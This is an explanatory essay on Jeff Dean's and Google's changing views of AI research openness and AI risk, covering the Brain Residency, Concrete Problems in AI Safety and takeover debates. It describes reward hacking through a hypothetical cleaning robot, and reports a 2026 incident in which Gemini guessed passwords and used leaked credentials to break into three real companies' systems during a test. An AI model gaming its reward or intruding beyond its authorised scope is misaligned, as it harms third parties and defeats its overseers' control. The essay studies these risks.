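In 2023 Google told researchers that it would release AI papers only after it had a chance to use the findings in products, Fox Business reported, citing the Washington Post. The change came partly from concern that Google's papers had helped OpenAI develop ChatGPT.

In April 2025, the Financial Times reported further restrictions at Google DeepMind after speaking to seven current and former scientists, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). Staff now needed several approvals to publish, and some papers had to wait six months, according to Investing.com's *Google’s DeepMind slows research publications to maintain AI edge* (2025). Researchers also said the company had held back work that showed Google's models performing worse and work that exposed weaknesses in OpenAI's, according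 to Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage*. All three articles retell the same report, so they don't corroborate one another.

A six-month delay protects a commercial lead, but the field eventually learns the result. Suppressing unfavourable results is worse for science because the published papers then make the company's models look better than they are.

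Dean had already described a selective policy in the Patel interview, apparently recorded in December 2024. He said Google might not publish techniques it considered "super critical". If a technique was important for products, Google might use it first, then decide whether to publish a full paper or only a brief description. His example was low-light photography on Google's Pixel phones, which was in the product before Google published a proper research paper. He said Google published other work openly. Shazeer said that Google now published "a little less" overall.

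Google had already used the TPU before publishing about it, so this order was not entirely new. The bigger change from the 2017 post was that Dean now openly included never publishing as an option.

Google's public language has changed less than its reported practice. In *Google Research 2025*, Matias (December 2025) still wrote of "bold moonshots" and curiosity-driven research. Dean has since left Google to found Discovery Loop, a public benefit company that aims to automate scientific research. Huxiu reports that sharing results is one of the company's goals, but it is too early to tell how much it will publish.

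### The Brain Residency

Google Brain members in the 2016 session had backgrounds in graphic design, art history, journalism, economics and English literature, according to Tom's Hardware. The one member without a degree had taught himself to program. Dean said the residents included physicists, biologists and neuroscientists. He valued this mixture because people with different expertise could achieve things together that none could alone.

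These residents were in the Brain Residency, a one-year programme that Google launched in October 2015. The first 27 arrived in June 2016. Some had just finished a bachelor's degree, and others had doctorates or years of experience in industry (Dean and Phillips, 2017, *Google Brain Residency Program*).

Google Research's *Google AI Residency Program* describes the training as it stood when applications opened for the 2018 intake. Applicants needed a degree in a technical subject or equivalent experience. Residents began with two weeks of orientation and introductory classes, then did a project lasting up to a week. After that they chose longer projects from a list or proposed their own, with mentors suited to each project. Google expected them to read papers and encouraged them to publish.

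Raffel, for example, began his year by trying to build a model that would learn which parts of a sequence, such as a speech recording, it could skip. On a standard speech test, the model got about 30% of the sounds wrong, compared with about 17% for the best systems. He published the idea as a short workshop paper anyway, then reused it in a new form of attention. Unlike ordinary attention, this form only moved forward through the input, so it could start producing output before the input had finished, and doubling the input's length only doubled the computation. This led to a full paper at ICML.

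*The Google Brain Residency Program* (Metz and Liu, 2017) reports that by July 2017 the residents had published more than 30 papers and had 18 more under review. That September, Dean said more than 40 had been accepted. This is about one and a half papers per resident, but residents often wrote with senior staff, and the total may include workshop papers. One early paper, by the resident Azalia Mirhoseini with Shazeer, Dean and others, was about "mixture of experts", a design that activates only a few parts of a large network for each input. Huxiu reports that most leading models now use this design. The second group had 35 residents according to Metz and Liu and Google's review of 2017, or 36 according to Dean's post.

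### Whether researchers needed a doctorate

The programme shows that someone could start research at Brain without a doctorate. It is weaker evidence that doctorates were unnecessary, especially on a team where about 78% of those who described their education in the 2016 thread had one. Some residents, including Raffel, already had doctorates, and Google did not report how many papers came from those who didn't. Google also selected the residents from among applicants, then gave them excellent mentors and far more computing power than most students had. They might have done just as well in a good doctoral programme.

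The residents' later careers also complicate the case against doctorates. Many stayed at Brain as researchers or engineers, but most of those who left began doctorates, at universities including Berkeley, Stanford and Toronto. Melody Guan had planned a doctorate in statistics but, because of her year at Brain, chose computer science at Stanford instead. Raffel compared the residency to a year of a doctorate. So the residents still needed research training, and Brain provided some of it without requiring a doctorate first. For a beginner reading the 2016 thread, the residency was a real alternative to a doctorate, but it took only a few dozen people a year.

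Google later opened the programme to other research groups and renamed it the Google AI Residency. According to Meckley (2019), in *Highlights from the 3rd Cohort of the Google AI Residency Program*, it had grown to nearly 100 residents from nine locations by November 2019, and residents in the next intake could extend their stay to 18 months. In the same post, Google Research invited applications for a fifth group in 2020.

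Google does not appear to have announced when or why the residency ended, or to have named a replacement. Google DeepMind's Student Researcher Program now offers placements of 12 to 24 weeks. Applicants must be enrolled in a bachelor's, master's or doctoral programme, so the self-taught programmer from the 2016 thread would not qualify.

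## Dean's answer on catastrophic risk, safety and diversity

In 2016, someone asked about the people who build AI, citing Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist who worried that the field lacked "humanistic thinking". Dean's reply made headlines. He said an AI apocalypse did not worry him personally, and he called it "a completely made-up fear". But the "lack of diversity" among AI researchers, and across computer science as a whole, did trouble him.

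This is the version in Bhuiyan's Recode report, as a blog reposted it on 18 August. Information Age reported on 19 August that Dean wasn't worried about an apocalypse but had concerns about "AI safety and policy" as well as about diversity. It leaves out the phrase "completely made-up fear". Bhuiyan leaves out safety, so someone who read only Recode could easily conclude that Dean thought AI's dangers were imaginary. Information Age puts "AI safety and policy" in quotation marks as Dean's own words, so it is fairer to judge him on the two reports together.

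### Which danger Dean dismissed

An AI apocalypse usually means that AI kills most people or permanently takes control of the world from them, although neither report includes a definition from Dean. Less dramatic dangers include accidents, in which a system does something harmful that its designers did not intend, and misuse, in which a criminal exploits a system that works perfectly. AI can also harm society without any malfunction or attack, for example by putting people out of work or serving some groups worse than others.

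Dean dismissed only the risk of an apocalypse. "AI safety" normally covers accidents, and "policy" could cover both misuse and harm to society. But many people who feared an apocalypse in 2016 were thinking of a very large accident. Someone who worries about accidents but considers a catastrophic accident made up needs a reason to think accidents will stay small, and neither report includes one from Dean.

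"Made-up" is also ambiguous. Dean may have meant that nobody had evidence that such a catastrophe was coming, which was reasonable to say in 2016. If he meant that it could not happen, his claim was much stronger.

### The cleaning robot

Seven weeks before the session, Google announced a paper on accidents, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016). Three of its six authors, Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and Dan Mané, gave Google Brain as their affiliation. The others were at Stanford, Berkeley and OpenAI. Olah and Mané also took part in the Reddit session.

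The paper is about unintended and harmful behaviour caused by mistakes in building a machine learning system, such as choosing the wrong objective function (the score that the system learns to maximise). Amodei and colleagues explain five problems using an imaginary office-cleaning robot.

The first is negative side effects. If the robot earns points only for cleaning and a vase is in its way, it will knock the vase over. The designer could subtract points for broken vases, but an office contains many other things the robot should leave alone. A general penalty for changing the room would give the robot a reason to stop people from changing it. The designer could instead compare the room with how it would have looked if the robot had done nothing. But "doing nothing" is hard to define, since a robot that goes limp while carrying a heavy box will drop it.

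Reward hacking means getting a high score in a way that defeats the score's purpose. A robot that earns points when it sees no mess in an office can get full marks without cleaning, either by switching off its vision or by covering the mess with something it can't see through.

Scalable oversight is a problem when the designers know what they want but can't check the robot's work often enough. For example, the robot should throw away stray sweet wrappers but keep stray phones. It could learn the difference by asking the staff about each object, but they would soon tire of answering. Safe exploration is about the mistakes a robot makes while learning. It can try out different ways of mopping, but it should never try putting a wet mop in an electrical socket. Distributional shift means that conditions differ from those in training. Habits that are safe in an office may be dangerous on a factory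 floor, and the robot may not notice that conditions have changed.

In Google's announcement, *Bringing Precision to the AI Safety Discussion*, Olah called these "minor issues today, but important to address for future systems". He and his co-authors partly agreed with Dean. They thought extreme scenarios, such as a superintelligent machine with a badly chosen objective, often led to imprecise speculation, and that researchers could study accidents without invoking them.

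But "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" discussed those scenarios as a kind of accident and did not call them fiction. It also predicted that the underlying problems would become more important as AI systems learned by trial and error, worked in more complex surroundings and had less human supervision. The damage from a side effect depends on what the system controls and whether anyone can stop it. The same kind of mistake that breaks a vase in an office could do far more harm in a system that runs a power grid.

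A year later, *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) turned several of these problems into tests in simple simulated worlds. Two standard learning algorithms became good at collecting the reward they were given, but failed when that reward left out something the designers wanted. The researchers had expected this because neither algorithm had any way to handle the omission. By the end of 2017, there was experimental evidence that AI systems could go wrong in this way, though only in small simulations.

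### The argument for diversity

Dean only sketched his argument about diversity. It seems to go like this:

1. AI researchers come from a narrow range of backgrounds.
2. Their backgrounds affect which problems they work on and which faults they notice.
3. People with different expertise and perspectives can achieve things together that none of them could alone.
4. A more varied group of researchers would therefore build AI that improves more people's lives.

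There is good evidence that the field lacked diversity. Fortune (2019) reported figures from AI Now, a research group at New York University, showing that men made up 80% of professors specialising in AI, while women made up 15% of AI research staff at Facebook and 10% at Google. These figures cover only sex, and AI Now published them almost three years after the session, but the imbalance was very large.

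It is harder to show that researchers' backgrounds affect what they build. The usual example is facial recognition's higher error rate for dark-skinned women. Unrepresentative training data is a common cause of such errors, and any team can collect better data once it knows about the problem. Dean explained bias this way in a 2018 interview, which Saunders (2019) published as *First Person*. He said that a system trained on photographs of North American weddings may interpret photographs of Indian weddings as something quite different. He suggested collecting data that matches the system's intended use. Engineers can also adjust a trained model so that, other things being equal, two groups have the same chance of a given outcome.

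Both remedies depend on someone suspecting a fault. A researcher who has been to an Indian wedding is more likely to think of testing the system on one. This seems the best reason to believe that backgrounds matter, although it doesn't show how many faults a more varied team would catch, or whether thorough testing would catch them anyway.

Dean based his view of the benefits of working together on his experience with the Brain Residency's mix of scientists. The retinopathy project is further evidence, because the engineers needed ophthalmologists to grade the photographs. But these examples concern a mix of academic fields, which has different benefits from social diversity. A physicist and a biologist know different methods, yet they may come from the same country and social class and overlook the same things about who will use a product. Ten computer scientists from ten countries may notice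 different problems for users but all lack medical knowledge. The residents' range of degrees is therefore poor evidence for the benefits of social diversity.

Dean mentioned "other kinds of diversity" in 2016 and was more specific later. He told Saunders that because machine learning products affected billions of people, he wanted them "to be created by the breadth of people that use them". His example was Google's first African research lab, in Accra, which the company had announced in June 2018. Neowin also reported tweets in which he criticised racism in the field and said that AI was not welcoming to everyone. Li, then chief AI scientist at Google Cloud, had made a similar point in 2017. In an interview that Josh Clark quoted in *Melinda Gates and Fei-Fei Li Want to Liberate AI* (2017), she said the field was "missing a whole generation of diverse technologists and leaders".

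Dean's conclusion also depends on more than hiring a wider range of people. Those who notice a fault need the authority to fix it, or at least the freedom to report it, as the later dispute over Timnit Gebru's paper showed.

Diversity also does not resolve the fear of catastrophe. A varied team might think of more things the cleaning robot should avoid, but it could still leave something important out of the score. Dean did not have to choose between the two concerns. Amodei and colleagues strongly supported work on fairness and policy while writing a paper about accidents.

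### The case that the fear was real

In November 2016, Allan Dafoe, a political scientist at Yale, and Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, published *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence* in MIT Technology Review. They were replying to the AI researcher Oren Etzioni, who, like Dean, had dismissed the danger.

Etzioni had asked AI researchers when they expected superintelligence, and 67.5% had chosen "more than 25 years". He concluded that superintelligence was beyond the foreseeable horizon and so not a threat. Russell had given that answer himself and was still worried. He and Dafoe pointed out that nobody would ignore climate change just because its worst effects were decades away.

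They preferred a survey by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who had asked highly cited AI researchers about the effects of human-level AI. More than half of those who replied saw at least a 15% chance that the effects would be "on balance bad" or "extremely bad". That figure combines moderately bad outcomes with the end of humanity, so it shows that many experts were worried, but not how many expected an apocalypse.

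Dafoe and Russell's main argument, which does not depend on surveys, is that people may fail to specify everything they care about when they give a machine an objective. If the machine is more intelligent than they are, its actions may be hard to predict and impossible to reverse. This could happen even if the machine is not conscious or hostile, and people can start preparing for superintelligence before it is close.

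The two also warned against trusting experts who say that something will never happen. On 11 September 1933, the physicist Ernest Rutherford called the idea of extracting energy from atoms "moonshine". Less than 24 hours later, Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. The story is a good reason to doubt even a leading scientist's flat denial, but experts have also correctly dismissed many things.

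Etzioni answered that scientists should judge claims about AI risk using data. That is a sensible standard for existing systems, but nobody could collect data on a machine more intelligent than people. The weakest part of Dafoe and Russell's case is the step from a bad objective to irreversible damage, because weaker systems might reveal the problem first and give their designers time to fix it. Dafoe and Russell show how a catastrophe could happen without showing that it is likely. That is enough to answer someone who calls the fear completely made up, but not to establish how much of the field's effort the danger deserves.

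Dean had support within Google. In September 2017 John Giannandrea, the company's head of search and AI, said he was "definitely not worried about the AI apocalypse" and called the leap to talking about superhuman intelligence "unwarranted and borderline irresponsible" (Huddleston, 2017, *Google’s AI Chief Is ‘Definitely Not Worried About the AI Apocalypse’*). He said AI systems were far less general than a four-year-old child. He was right about the systems of 2017, which may explain why he had other priorities. But Dafoe and Russell had never said that superintelligence was close, and Giannandrea's argument against worrying gets weaker as systems become more general.

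### AGI and jobs in 2017

In an interview that Gigaom published in October 2017, Dean said that systems with fairly broad intelligence might arrive "in the next twenty or thirty years". Taken literally, that means between 2037 and 2047, though he said the estimate had "high error bars". He placed himself between people who thought artificial general intelligence (AGI) was around the corner and those who thought it was nearly impossible. If he already held this view during the Reddit session, he was not dismissing the apocalypse because he thought AGI was centuries away.

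The interviewer asked whether a world close to AGI would be good for humanity. Dean thought it would "almost uniformly be good", but said some uses would be "not so great". He compared it to the Industrial Revolution, saying that almost everyone once grew food, but that in many countries only a few per cent of people now do, which has freed the rest for other things.

The comparison is reasonable for technology that people direct, but it is of little use for understanding accidents like those in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. These include an AI system finding an unexpected way to raise its score, which a tractor can't do, even though it can injure its driver.

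Dean expected automation to cause uneven job losses, because a job made up of a few repetitive tasks would be easier to automate than one involving "a thousand different things every day". He was optimistic because people had found other work when farming changed. He thought how society should adapt was largely a question for governments.

Displaced farm workers could move to jobs that the new machines could not do. An AGI could learn many of those new jobs too, so the history of farming is a weaker guide to a world with AGI than to one with better specialised tools. Governments can tax, retrain and support people, but companies such as Google decide which jobs to automate and when to release the products that do it.

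By 2025, Dean's expectations were much more immediate. At an event that year, he predicted that AI systems would work at the level of junior engineers within a year, according to Sequoia Capital's *LIVE*. Such systems would still be far from AGI, but a junior engineer's job involves much more than a few repetitive tasks.

### "An engineering problem"

In the interview recorded in December 2024, Patel asked Dean and Noam Shazeer about a fast takeoff, in which AI systems do AI research and each generation helps build a better one more quickly. Within a couple of years, the systems might go from being good researchers to being superhuman. Shazeer thought such an acceleration was quite possible, and Dean did not dismiss it.

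Dean said that models could then solve problems of about ten steps 80% of the time. He expected that in two or three generations they would solve problems of 100 or 1,000 steps 90% of the time. If the steps succeed or fail independently, an 80% success rate over ten steps means failing at about 2.2% of individual steps. A 90% success rate means failing at about 0.1% of them over 100 steps, or about 0.01% over 1,000 steps. Dean was therefore expecting the failure rate per step to fall by a factor of roughly 20 to 200.

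He also talked about danger differently than he had in 2016. He said that people could use AI for misinformation and for "automated hacking of computer systems". He put himself "somewhere in the middle" between the extreme views that AI would overwhelm humanity and that nobody needed to worry. He said that policy and technical safeguards should steer AI away from a future in which "the computer will take over and have unlimited control". He called this "an engineering problem" and compared it to writing safe software for aircraft.

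This is a real change from calling the fear completely made up, because people don't design safeguards against a danger they consider imaginary. The change may be smaller than it looks, since Patel questioned Dean at length about a detailed scenario, while the Reddit remark was part of a single answer. Dean still considered the most pessimistic view extreme.

Patel objected that nobody leaves a Boeing 737 alone with a lot of computing power for two years and gets back version 1,000. He also worried that AI would eventually write much of the code for the systems that check AI. Dean answered that models could explore research ideas while people decided which changes to adopt. He added that Google could monitor and limit customers' use of a model if they had to reach it through Google's own systems. Shazeer thought that models could check one another, since recognising a bad answer is easier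 than producing a good one. Dean admitted that safety was not an easy problem but thought it was solvable.

His answer depends on people having time to understand what they approve. Yet earlier in the interview he had looked forward to researchers "gently steering" an automated search for new ideas that moved 100 times faster. If reviewers receive 100 times as many results, they have a hundredth of the time for each. They could ask AI to pick out the important results, but then they would be relying on the systems they were supposed to oversee.

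Dean himself is now trying to automate research at Discovery Loop, which he founded with Oriol Vinyals, Quoc Le and Sanjay Ghemawat (Constantin, *Google DeepMind shakeup*, 2026). The company wants to build a system that proposes hypotheses, designs and runs experiments, analyses the results and repeats the cycle, according to 凤凰网's *只失业了一秒钟！离开谷歌后，“AI教父”创业了* (2026). If Discovery Loop applies such a system to AI research, it will have to decide how much human checking to require in each cycle.

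### Gemini's break-ins and Hinton's warnings

Gemini broke into three companies' systems in May 2026, while Dean still worked at Google. Google confirmed this on 18 September, according to Sabin (2026) in *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap*. Irregular, an outside firm, was running an exercise in which Gemini had to retrieve information from a fictional company. That company shared its name with a real one, and Irregular had mistakenly left Gemini with internet access. Gemini guessed passwords until it got into one protected system, and entered others with login details from a public repository. It stopped when it identified the companies as real. Kerns (2026) wrote in *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry* that it reportedly took no information.

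This was an accident much like those Amodei and colleagues had described. Gemini did what the exercise required, but in a different environment from the one its testers had planned. Dean had mentioned automated hacking as something people might do with AI, but here it happened without anyone intending an attack.

The incident supports Dean's 2016 concern about safety. It is weak evidence for an apocalypse, because the hacking techniques were basic, Gemini stopped without being forced to, and there is no sign that it tried to gain power or resist control. But the safeguard that should have kept it offline had failed, so the outcome depended on Gemini recognising its situation. Irregular said it had notified the AI companies in late July, roughly two months or more after the break-ins, which aircraft engineers would consider slow for a serious fault.

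Geoffrey Hinton, who answered questions alongside Dean in 2016, left Google in May 2023 and has since warned publicly of a much worse outcome, that people could lose control of AI. Paul Christiano, who co-wrote *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, has publicly put a substantial probability on an AI takeover. He has argued that systems trained to do well on what people can measure may neglect what people want, which is the same problem as the cleaning robot's reward hacking but in a far more capable system.

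These are experts' judgements about something that has never happened, so we can't check them against a record of similar forecasts. Experts can be wrong to raise an alarm, just as Rutherford was wrong to dismiss one. Still, Christiano's fear is based on a fault that researchers can reproduce in small systems, so "completely made-up" is a poor description of it. The decade without a catastrophe doesn't show that Dean was right either, because the people he disagreed with mostly worried about machines more capable than any that existed in those years.
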